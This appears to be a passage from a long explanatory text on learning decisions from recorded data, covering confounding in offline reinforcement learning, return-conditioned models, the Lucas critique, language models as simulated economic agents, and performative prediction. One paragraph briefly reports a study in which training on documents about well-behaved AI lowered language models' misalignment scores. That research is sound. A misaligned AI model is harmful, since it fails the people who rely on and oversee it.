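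where the sum runs over possible futures. Predicting the future may still make learning more efficient. To choose better actions than the demonstrator, though, a model has to compare what would happen under each action, and it needs correct estimates of those effects.

The proof of the regret bound uses an untried action, so the bound measures the loss from missing support. The same reasoning applies to confounding in the two hospitals. A policy that treats a random share p of patients loses 12.5 × (1 − p) percentage points of survival in the first hospital and 21.5 × p in the second, compared with the better of treating everyone and treating no one. Treating about 37 percent of patients keeps the larger loss as small as possible, at 7.9 points in either hospital. A large enough randomized trial would show whether treatment improves survival, but a single patient wouldn't, because survival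 is partly a matter of chance.

### Planning for the worst case

When a trial isn't possible, a learner can still calculate the range of results that the records allow. Half the hospital's patients received the treatment and 63.5 percent of them survived, so these survivors make up 31.75 percent of all patients. Anywhere from none to all of the other half might have survived with treatment, which puts the survival rate from treating everyone between 31.75 and 81.75 percent. The same method gives a range for treating no one.

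| Policy | Lowest possible survival | Highest possible survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 31.75% | 81.75% | 77.5% |
| Treat no one | 42.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

Each range is 50 points wide because half the patients received the other option, and more records would not narrow it. A learner that picks the option with the better worst case would treat no one, which is again the wrong choice. Its guarantee of 42.5 percent is correct but not very useful, because the records show that leaving the decision to the doctors gives 74.25 percent.

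Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended these bounds to sequences of decisions. Their lower bound on the value of action a in state s is

P(a | s) × (average recorded reward + γ × expected value of the next state) + P(other actions | s) × (lowest possible reward + γ × value of the worst state)

where P(a | s) is how often the demonstrator took the action, and the values of later states are lower bounds too. For the cases where the demonstrator did something else, the formula assumes the worst.

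Their algorithm, Causal-DQN, trains a neural network to estimate this bound. It builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from screen images. Each recorded step updates the values of all the actions. The action the demonstrator took gets the usual Q-learning target, and every other action gets the worst-case target. To estimate the value of the worst state, the algorithm samples some states at random and takes the lowest value.

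The researchers tested it on 12 Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the learner but not from the demonstrator. In Pong, for example, they hid the opponent and the score. The demonstrator tends to aim for the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so shots to the center look more effective in the data than they are. The table shows average scores in five of the games.

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN on the demonstrator's data | Causal-DQN on the demonstrator's data |
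|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 281.6 | 980.0 |

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 over the 12 games, and an ordinary DQN averaged 0.10 on the same kind of data. A DQN that learned by playing the masked games averaged 0.13. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, including Gopher, where the player protects carrots from a tunneling gopher. The demonstrator follows the gopher's movements underground. Causal-DQN couldn't see the tunnels, so it waited near the center until the gopher started to dig its way out.

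These are large gains, but handling confounding may account for only part of them. The ordinary DQN had neither BCQ's constraint nor CQL's penalty, so extrapolation error probably hurt it too. Assuming the worst about actions the demonstrator didn't take would also reduce that error. A comparison with CQL on the same masked games would help separate the two effects. Li and colleagues also stopped training after only a million steps, and they report that the DQN that practiced for itself usually began to improve after three million.

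The games also suit the method. The bound is tightest for actions that the demonstrator takes nearly every time, so the algorithm tends to favor those actions, which are usually good when the demonstrator is an expert. In the hospital, doctors' choices split evenly among patients with similar records, and the bounds gave very little information.

Further assumptions can narrow the ranges. In a *sensitivity analysis*, an analyst sets a limit on how much the hidden factor could matter and calculates the range of results possible within it. For the hospital, suppose the survival rates of the patients the doctors treated and those they didn't would differ by at most d points if both groups were treated or if neither was. Survival would then be within d/2 points of 63.5 percent if everyone received treatment and within d/2 points of 85 percent if no one did. For any d below 21.5, these ranges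 don't overlap, and the analyst would confidently conclude that the treatment is harmful. But such a limit would be too low, because the real differences are 28 points with treatment and 40 points without it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an estimate when the range is narrow, but a narrow range is reliable only if the chosen limit is correct, which the records can't confirm.

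An *instrument* can also narrow the ranges. It influences which treatment people receive but affects the outcome only through that treatment, as distance to a clinic might. In simulations in *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026), methods that assumed no hidden confounder got steadily worse as the confounder became stronger. When it was strongest, one method chose the right treatment only about 57 percent of the time. The ranges from an instrument remained valid but became wider, so even an ideal worst-case rule made more mistakes.

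If the learner can practice after studying the records, the upper bounds may be more useful than the lower ones. Juliani and colleagues calculate the most that an agent could earn from each state and give it extra reward for moving towards states with higher bounds. These rewards take a form that doesn't change which policy is best, though an overoptimistic bound may still waste practice. On their confounded robot tasks, agents given these rewards consistently did better than agents given no extra rewards or extra rewards based on CQL.

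### Asking a sequence model for a high score

Some methods don't estimate values. The *Decision Transformer*, from 2021, is a sequence model like those used in language models. It learns to predict each recorded action from the history so far and the total reward the person went on to earn. To use it, someone specifies a high total reward, and the model produces the actions that usually preceded such a reward.

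This can confuse luck with skill. Let g be the requested reward. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the model chooses action a with probability

π_human(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Suppose people in the records choose equally often between a guaranteed 90 cents and a lottery ticket that pays a dollar 10 percent of the time and otherwise pays nothing. If someone asks the model for a dollar, P(g | s, a) is zero for the safe choice, so the model always takes the ticket. It earns 10 cents on average, while the people in the records earned 50. Everyone in the records who got a dollar had taken the ticket, but asking for a dollar doesn't make the ticket more likely to win, just as an action a model chose itself is no evidence of hidden facts.

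Asking for 90 cents would solve this problem, but other cases have no such solution. Suppose that one method of repairing a machine works 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and people use the better one in only 10 percent of cases. Successes then come equally often from both methods:

0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

A model that imitates only the successful repairs uses each method half the time and succeeds 50 percent of the time. That is better than the people's 18 percent but far below the 90 percent it could reach by comparing the two methods' success rates in the records and always using the better one.

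The problem disappears when the environment always responds in the same way. If it departs from its usual response with probability at most ε at each step, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that

requested reward − average reward earned ≤ ε × (1/q + 2) × H²

where q is the share of recorded runs that earned the requested reward and H is the number of steps. (Each step's reward is between 0 and 1.) With ε = 0 the model delivers what the user asked for, as long as the records contain it. When it is rare in the records, even a little randomness can be costly. These models also can't, in general, combine the good first half of one person's run with the good second half of another's, which Q-learning can do.

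Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same weakness in experiments. In a gambling task with a safe action worth 1, the Decision Transformer's best average score across all requested rewards was −0.02, while CQL scored 1.0. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and CQL 0.70. Training the Decision Transformer on all five million steps of the 2048 data instead of 5 percent didn't improve its results.

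Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into groups so that knowing a run's group doesn't help predict how the random events turned out. It then replaces each run's reward with its group's average. In the lottery example, one group could contain everyone who took the ticket, with an average of 10 cents, and the other everyone who took the sure payment, with an average of 90 cents. Asking for a high average now leads to the sure payment. ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling task and 0.81 in 2048. It has to learn a good model of how the environment responds, and its training can be sensitive to the settings.

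Developers of language models use a related method when they generate many answers, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact imitation of successes can't make a policy worse when success is a matter of yes or no. For a single decision, the new success rate is

old rate × (1 + variance of success rates across actions / old rate²)

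where each action counts in proportion to how often the old policy chose it. In the repair example this gives 18 × 2.78 = 50 percent. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, imitating successes raises the rate only from 50 to 50.005 percent.

The lottery is consistent with this result. When the model is asked for exactly a dollar, 90 cents counts as a failure, so the model gets better at winning dollars while its average earnings fall. Russo warns that selecting runs above a reward threshold can go wrong in the same way.

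The guarantee also requires that the old policy's choices depend only on what the new model can observe. The hospital's doctors break this condition because they respond to severity, which the model can't observe. About 43 percent of the survivors in their records received the treatment, so a model that imitates only the successful cases would treat about 43 percent of patients, chosen at random. Its survival rate would be 70.3 percent, compared with 74.25 percent for the doctors and 71.25 percent for a model that imitates all the cases, including the deaths.

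## The Lucas critique and people who adjust to a new policy

The hospital's patients respond to a treatment the same way no matter who chose it. Workers, shoppers and investors may respond less consistently to a government's actions, because they plan ahead based on what they expect the government to do. An estimate of how they respond that is accurate under one policy can therefore be wrong under the next.

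The economist Robert Lucas made this argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) against the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. The models' equations related quantities such as income, spending, prices and wages, and economists estimated the coefficients from historical data. To evaluate a policy, they put the planned taxes or money supply into the equations and kept the coefficients fixed.

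Lucas assumes that the equations summarize people's decision rules, such as how much of a pay rise a household spends. He also assumes that the best decision rule depends on how people expect incomes, prices and taxes to behave, and that these expectations depend partly on the policy in force. A new policy therefore changes the coefficients.

The same argument applies to the recorded trajectories that a model learns from. If the environment contains people, its response to an action a in state s includes their choices:

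P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(people choose b | s, a, rule) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over everything people might do, and "rule" is the policy they believe is in force. When a model replaces a human policymaker and people notice, the first factor can change even if the model takes the same action in the same state.

In one of Lucas's examples, households base their spending on the income they expect in the long run, which they estimate from a weighted average of past incomes. Suppose each year counts for 60 percent as much as the year after it, and households discount the future by about 5 percent a year. The government then promises everyone a permanent supplement. Households that believe the promise immediately raise their spending by the full amount that a permanent rise in income justifies. An equation fitted to past behavior predicts only 43 percent of that increase in the first year and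 66 percent in the second, because many past income increases were temporary. The forecast eventually catches up in this case, but Lucas shows that it never does if the supplement keeps growing.

The error can also be large. Economists had estimated the effect of tax credits for investment as if firms expected each credit to last forever. But a temporary credit gives firms a reason to bring projects forward before it expires. For a credit that is available for one year at a time, with gaps of five years on average, Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the usual method implied. (He expected a more realistic model of delays to lower this figure somewhat.)

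### A trade-off that disappears

The Phillips curve is the most famous case. Let the output gap be the percentage by which an economy's output exceeds its normal level, and suppose that

output gap = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While people expect inflation of 2 percent, the records follow a simpler pattern:

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

According to this equation, inflation of 6 percent raises output by 2 percent. A government that tries it will get the extra output at first. Once people expect 6 percent, however, the pattern becomes

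output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 3

and the average gain is zero. If the government then returns to 2 percent inflation, output falls 2 percent below normal until expectations adjust again.

The constant moved from −1 to −3, because it contained people's expectations all along. The coefficient of 0.5 didn't move.

Even the 0.5 is fixed only for some changes of policy. In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own product rise but can't tell at first whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They produce more only to the extent that they believe the first explanation, so

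slope = k × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where k is how strongly they respond to a rise that they know affects only their own product. τ² measures how much individual prices vary relative to one another, and σ² how unpredictable the general price level is. If k is 1 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 0.5. A policy that makes inflation erratic and triples σ² lowers the slope to 0.25, because a higher price is now weaker evidence of higher demand. The 0.5 is therefore a *structural relation* for changes in average inflation, meaning that it stays the same under them, but not for changes in how much inflation varies.

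In the United States, inflation reached 12 percent in December 1974 and unemployment reached 9 percent the following year, which the old curve ruled out. Many economists took this as confirmation of the critique. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015), in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, found that the builders of the models disagreed. Economists such as Lawrence Klein and Alan Blinder questioned whether changes in people's behavior explained much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Oil prices had also risen sharply, and a supply shock can raise both inflation and unemployment without any change in how people form expectations.

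### Why a randomized trial may not be enough

Lucas acknowledged that the founders of econometrics, particularly Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen, had anticipated most of his criticisms. Goutsmedt and colleagues trace the idea to Ragnar Frisch, who called a relation *autonomous* if it would still hold after changes elsewhere in the economy. Trygve Haavelmo developed this notion in 1944 and illustrated it with a car. On a flat, dry road, each position of the accelerator gives a certain top speed. A driver can rely on that relation until someone alters the engine, but can't predict the new speeds from earlier data on pedal positions and speeds, however much there is.

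A large enough randomized trial would have solved the confounding in the hospital example, but it may not solve this problem. Suppose a central bank set inflation at random, a little above or below the 2 percent that people expect. It would correctly measure the effect of surprise inflation as 0.5, but that result would be a poor guide to the effect of keeping inflation at 6 percent. A useful trial would have to last until people had learned the new policy and adjusted to it.

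Central banks face this problem when they use estimates of how the economy responded to past surprises in interest rates. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that holding interest rates on a chosen path may require a series of surprises in the same direction. People who look ahead would notice the pattern and revise their beliefs about future policy, and the old estimates would no longer be correct. The paper also gives the standard defense, from Eric Leeper and Tao Zha, that a small enough intervention may go unnoticed for a long time.

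Lucas was less confident about short horizons. If a government announces that an income tax surcharge is temporary, households will keep up their spending and pay the tax out of savings, so they will immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income.

### Modeling what people want

Lucas's proposed cure was to model how people's behavior depends on the policy. A simple version in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique* (Marcellino and Salmon, 2001) shows how this works. Suppose that people respond to the policy they expect next period, and that policy tends to persist:

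response = b × expected policy next period

expected policy next period = r × policy now

In the records, people respond by b × r for each unit of current policy. If b is 2 and r is 0.9, the measured coefficient is 1.8. If the government adopts a rule that makes its actions fade faster, lowering r to 0.5, the coefficient falls to 1.0. An economist can't predict this drop from the 1.8 alone, and needs separate estimates of b and r in order to replace r and keep b.

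Economists try to trace b back to things that policy shouldn't affect, chiefly people's preferences and the available technology. They then solve for what people would do under each policy. They usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's forecasts match the probabilities in the model. Models of this kind that cover a whole economy are called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a smaller change that kept two existing models and gave the people in them rational expectations.

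Lucas claimed only that economists could forecast how people would respond to policies that follow a rule people understand. If a government improvises, people can't work out what to expect, and economists can't work out how they will respond. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses must take citizens into their confidence.

A parameter that economists call structural can still change with policy. Many DSGE models assume that a fixed share of firms can change their prices in any quarter. But firms would surely change prices more often at 50 percent inflation than at 2 percent, so this share depends on policy. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that economists have attacked the assumption for this reason. A model can also have the wrong preferences or technology, in which case its precise answers don't describe the real economy.

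A deeper objection is that Lucas's method is open to his own critique, which Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing. Marcellino and Salmon similarly argue that fully rational people know governments change policy, so their decision rules should already allow for it, and a new policy should give them no reason to adopt new ones. Marcellino and Salmon also suggest that people who distrust their own forecasts might choose rules that work tolerably under many policies. Such people would behave in much the same way after a policy change.

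Others doubt that people expect what the economist's model predicts. Mason's *The Lucas Critique: A Critique* gives the example of owners of an asset that has recently risen in price. Those who sincerely believe it will keep rising are the most persuasive sellers, so they get better prices and come to own more of the market, even if they are wrong. An outside analyst could then predict things the people involved don't.

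The basic argument still holds despite these objections. People's responses can depend on the policy, and a fixed coefficient may hide that dependence. Data are needed to determine how strong the dependence is.

### How far estimated relations have moved

A variable is *superexogenous* for a relation if economists can estimate the relation without modeling how the variable is determined, and if the relation's coefficients stay the same when the way the variable is determined changes. To test for this, an economist looks for a date when the policy rule clearly changed and checks whether the coefficients that describe people's behavior changed at the same time. In the example above, the coefficient should fall from 1.8 to 1.0. If it stays at 1.8, either people were not looking ahead in the way Lucas assumed or the data are too noisy to show the change.

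In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Neil Ericsson and John Irons sorted the journal articles that cited Lucas by whether they tested his critique or took it for granted. They found almost no evidence that it mattered empirically. But Jesper Lindé reported in *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001) that the tests are weak. When he simulated economies in which people did adjust to new policies, the tests often failed to detect the adjustment in samples as short as the real ones.

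Estimates suggested that the US central bank's behavior had changed over the previous decades, yet simple equations that predicted the economy from its own past appeared stable. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005), Glenn Rudebusch showed that plausible models with forward-looking people would produce this result. The changes in policy had been too small, and the equations too insensitive to them, for their shifts to be detected amid the noise in the data.

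The historical record is therefore reassuring about policies that resemble past ones, but it provides almost no evidence about much larger changes. Some institutions hedge by using more than one model. As of 2015, according to Goutsmedt and colleagues, the French Treasury ran a model open to the Lucas critique alongside a DSGE model.

### Transformers trained on simulated economies

Lucas criticized equations that were mostly linear and had few variables. A *transformer*, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can represent much more complicated relations, and it might learn how people's behavior depends on policy without anyone specifying it. The economists Gupta and Imas, in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, tested this on data simulated from a New Keynesian model, a standard type of economic model in which prices adjust slowly and the central bank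 sets interest rates by a rule that everyone knows. They trained the transformer on simulated histories and tested it on parameter values that weren't used in training.

The transformer's forecasts of output, inflation and interest rates over 50 periods nearly matched the true values, though they slightly underestimated the extreme peaks and troughs. It did less well on *impulse responses*, the paths the economy follows after a single shock. It usually got the direction of the first effect and the rough size of later effects right, but its paths swung back and forth too much and sometimes changed sign. This is a serious fault when deciding on an interest rate, because the impulse response shows what the decision would do. A linear model that predicted each variable from past values had about ten times the transformer's mean squared error and greatly exaggerated the initial effects of shocks.

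After other economists commented, Gupta and Imas added that the comparison had been uneven because the transformer received the economy's parameters and current shocks, which no real forecaster has. They also acknowledged that a linear model should fit this simulated economy well, leaving little room for improvement. In a second experiment, the transformer received only the three observable variables and still clearly beat a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden states. This result is better evidence of forecasting ability. Impulse responses would bear more directly on Lucas's question, but Gupta and Imas don't report them for this experiment.

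The parameters would have helped the first transformer only if they varied in training. If they did, the training data covered behavior under many policies, and the test required interpolating between them. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, set a harder test by training models under one policy rule and testing them under another. The models had to predict the next period from the current one and the coming shocks. Xu then retrained them on the same amount of simulated data from a wide range of policies and shocks. The table gives their errors under the new rule, scaled by how much each variable normally varies. Errors under the original rule were between about 0.004 and 0.08.

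| Model and training data | New rule for government spending | New rule for interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, original policy only | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Linear, many policies | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Transformer, original policy only | 2.91 | 0.19 |
| Transformer, many policies | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The transformer did much worse than the linear model when the spending rule changed and it had data from the original policy only. When the central bank doubled its response to inflation, both made fairly small errors. According to Xu, the results differ because higher and more persistent spending pushes the economy into states that the training data lacked, while a stricter central bank keeps it closer to normal. New rules for unemployment benefits, carbon taxes and the cost of starting a firm also moved the simulated economies into new states, with errors from 3.3 to 18.9.

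Much of this failure therefore comes from a lack of support, as in offline reinforcement learning, where the data don't adequately cover the situations a new policy creates, and not only from people changing their decision rules. The small errors for the interest-rate rule are consistent with Rudebusch's explanation of why past changes were hard to detect.

Training on many policies helped a great deal, but Xu points out that the test policies lay within the range covered by the wider data. A real economy has only one history, with few policy regimes, so the missing data must come from a structural model and will be only as good as that model. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) trains a transformer on millions of histories simulated with such a model, mixed with real data. It evaluates the transformer by its forecasts, which by Lucas's argument can be excellent even if the transformer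 would be wrong about a new policy.

### Language models as simulated people

Researchers can also try to predict how people would respond to an untried policy by asking a language model to play them. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) proposes giving a model an income, preferences and information, much as economists do with the idealized people in their theories, and observing what it chooses. Unlike a fixed coefficient, a simulated person can read a policy announcement and reason about it. *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) argues that researchers can use such simulations to explore conditions that no historical data cover, but warns that the answers may reflect the model's biases.

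There is some evidence that such simulations carry over to new situations. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, built simulated players using human data from a few games and tested them on 1,500 games drawn at random from a set of 883,320 new ones. On average, the simulated players predicted people's first moves better than game-theoretic equilibria or an established model of limited reasoning did. A first move in an unfamiliar game is a good analogy for the first response to a new policy, but it is less informative about what people do after living with the policy for years.

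*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 language models could predict real economic decisions. The models were given the histories of American households and asked, for example, how much each household would spend after the tax rebates of 2001 or the stimulus payments of 2008. On numerical questions about policies and shocks, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had 13.6 percent less error than a baseline that predicted no response from the household. On most of the benchmark, a conventional statistical method trained separately for each task did better than any of the unmodified language models.

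Huang and colleagues trained a small open model on the other tasks, leaving out the policy questions, and averaged 16 predictions for each household. The model improved markedly, even on the policy questions, which matters because a truly new policy has no data to train on. Performance was also just as good on surveys released after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers probably don't explain it. However, the rebates of 2001 and 2008 are among the most studied in economics, and the models' training data may have included the research on them. Most of the policy questions also concern a single payment, shock or hypothetical choice, so they only partly test Lucas's main case, a lasting change in the rules.

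Language models can simulate people's answers realistically and still misjudge the effects of an intervention, so the common test of comparing simulated answers with real ones isn't enough. Li and Ji (2026) show this in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They had three language models simulate 59,508 participants in an experiment that tested 11 ways of influencing attitudes and behavior on climate change in 62 countries. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as those of ordinary regressions. But the models misjudged the average effects of the interventions by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions did.

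Showing the models real answers from similar participants made the individual predictions more accurate and the estimated effects worse in eight of nine comparisons. In the worst case, the error in the estimated effect on behavior rose from 8 to 44 points. The simulated people also acted too consistently with their beliefs. Belief in climate change had a correlation of 0.11 with taking action among real participants and 0.39 in one model's simulations. Li and Ji used small models that are now well out of date, so current models may well do better. Their warning about the choice of test applies to any model, because matching how people behave under the present policy is weak evidence that a model can predict how they would behave under another.

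A language model can also change the people it is simulating when a researcher changes the policy. Suppose a savings subsidy has no effect at all. Thrifty people save $200 a month with or without it, other people save $50, and each group makes up half the population. In real life, though, thrifty people are more likely to sign up. If a researcher tells a model that a 40-year-old woman receives the subsidy, it may give her an 80 percent chance of being thrifty, and if she doesn't receive it, a 20 percent chance. The expected savings are then

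with the subsidy: 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $50 = $170

without the subsidy: 0.2 × $200 + 0.8 × $50 = $80

The simulation shows a $90 gain from a policy that has no effect. The researcher assigned the subsidy, but the model treated it as evidence about the woman, as if she had chosen it.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026, *The Illusion of Intervention*) looked for this error by asking simulated people about traits the experiment couldn't affect, such as race or citizenship. In one test, the people read a leading statement before answering a political question. In others, they discussed a book or film with an assistant that was positive or negative about it. Their answers about fixed traits often differed between the two versions of a test, so the researchers were comparing different people. Two of the smallest and oldest models showed hardly any difference in the film test. Lin and colleagues had expected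 these models to be the weakest at inferring what a prompt leaves out, and they regard the error as a natural result of being good at such inference.

Their remedy is to describe each person in more detail and use the same description in both versions of the experiment. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes increased the differences at first. Adding the person's answers to questions about the experiment's topic usually reduced the differences, although for one model they hardly changed.

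## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

A forecast can change people's behavior just as a government policy can. If a bank's model rates a borrower as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions *performative*. In its framework, once a model with parameters θ is in use, new data come from a distribution D(θ). Ordinary supervised learning assumes that D is the same for every θ.

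The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data produced by deploying it, so a developer who retrained it on that data would get the same model. The framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't cover people who need time to work out how a model behaves, as in the examples about economic policy.

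### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Suppose that a video platform predicts how many minutes visitors will spend on a video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. If the platform predicts θ minutes, the average visitor watches for

10 + 0.5 × θ

minutes. The platform starts with a prediction of 0 and repeatedly replaces it with the last observed average. Its predictions go to 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and the remaining distance to 20 halves each time. A prediction of 20 comes true, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

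If each predicted minute added 1.2 minutes of viewing instead of 0.5, the predictions would go to 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, with each increase 1.2 times the one before. The only prediction that would come true is −50, and retraining moves away from it. (A real platform would run out of viewers' time, so the formula would stop being correct at some point.)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

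ε < γ / β

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, the most the data can shift per unit change in θ. The *strong convexity* γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward. The *smoothness* β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity has to be below 1, which is why retraining converges at 0.5 but not at 1.2. When the sensitivity reaches the limit, retraining never converges in some cases.

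A penalty on large predictions can rescue it. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyzes a squared penalty of strength δ, which changes the update to

next prediction = (10 + 1.2 × θ) / (1 + δ)

This converges whenever the size of the feedback, here 1.2, is less than 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 33.3 minutes. People then watch for 50 minutes, so every forecast is a third too low, and further retraining won't correct this error.

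Hardt's result is more useful for ranking. If feedback is equally strong for all videos, the final predictions are proportional to the part of the viewing time that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the *stable signal*, so better videos get higher predictions. If the strength varies, the order can be wrong. Without a penalty, the prediction for a video with a stable signal of 10 minutes and feedback of 0.5 settles at 20 minutes, while the prediction for a video with a stable signal of 8 minutes and feedback of 0.7 settles at 26.7 minutes.

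Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the feedback. In the original example, the prediction rose by 10 and then by 5, so the feedback is 5/10 = 0.5, and the platform could go directly to 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. This works only if nothing else changes between the rounds. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that other things usually do change in realistic settings, and it models data that shift partly because of the deployed model and partly for outside reasons.

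### Stable models and optimal models

The stable prediction of 20 minutes is also the optimal one, because the prediction affects the average viewing time but not how much viewing times vary between visitors. The stable and optimal predictions differ when a prediction makes outcomes easier or harder to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same numbers can describe loans.

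A lender has two equally large groups of borrowers. It predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the risky group and 0.5 − θ for the safe group. Because the predictions affect interest rates, the actual rates are

risky group: 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.25 × θ

safe group: 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.25 × θ

The stable model has θ = 0.1/(1 − 0.25), and the optimal model has θ = 0.1/(1 − 2 × 0.25).

| Model | θ | Predicted default rate, risky group | Actual default rate, risky group | Average squared error |
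|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, which pushes more of the risky borrowers into default. Its forecasts are off by five percentage points, but outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict, which more than offsets this error. The model is optimal only in that it minimizes the lender's prediction error, without accounting for the borrowers' interests.

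Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the stable and optimal parameters are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the data. So when a model has little influence, retraining leads to a nearly optimal model.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

A prediction is *self-fulfilling* if people's response to it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and *self-defeating* if their response makes it less likely. The loan and video predictions are self-fulfilling. A navigation app's prediction of the fastest route is self-defeating when so many drivers take that route that it slows down.

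Predictions about AI may come true because models are trained on them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with varying amounts of discussion about how AI systems behave. Adding more synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened such effects but didn't remove them.

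Some self-defeating predictions can't be correct whatever their value. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above 50 percent. There are always few cases with distancing and many without it. A forecast of 80 percent is therefore followed by few cases, and a forecast of 30 percent by many.

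The proposed solution is to make a separate forecast for each response, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever policymakers decide. But they are forecasts of P(Y | do(A)), so making them requires knowing how distancing affects cases, which past records may not show.

Responses jump in this way wherever people act on a threshold, as when physicians treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a certain level. A tiny change in the model can then change a patient's treatment, so no finite sensitivity describes the shift. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore regard the assumption of weak, smooth influence as plainly false in practice. Without that assumption, finding a stable model can be very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*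 (2026) proves that the problem is PPAD-hard even when the sensitivity is only slightly above the limit, so computer scientists don't expect a fast general method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the developer choose at random among several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces. For convex losses, their algorithm can find an approximately stable mixture no matter how people respond. The number of models it deploys is roughly proportional to d × log(1/error), where d is the number of parameters, so each tenfold gain in precision requires only a fixed number of extra deployments. Earlier methods needed exponentially more deployments, which matters for a company that can release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

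Stability of this kind can be of little use to the people who rely on the forecasts. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster could announce 50 percent half the time and 51 percent the other half, with many cases following each forecast of 50 percent and few following each forecast of 51 percent. This mixture is approximately stable because no fixed number would have done noticeably better over the whole period, but nobody could use it to plan.

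Predictions can also affect the people a developer observes differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study cases such as an app whose developer has data only on existing users. In the worst case, the model's predictions shift existing users' behavior toward what it predicts and the wider population's behavior away from it, so the model looks accurate until the developer relies on it for new users.

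### Accurate models that harm patients

In medicine, a self-fulfilling prediction can conceal a fatal mistake. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses the case of a patient in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patient dies, and the prediction appears correct in the records even if the patient would have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that doctors have trouble learning from such cases even when the patient would have died anyway, because the prediction still changed how the patient died.

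A model for predicting pneumonia deaths would have had the opposite problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted patients' risk of death so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the models, a set of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk of death below that of the general population. Using the model to treat these patients as outpatients could have removed the care that kept their risk low.

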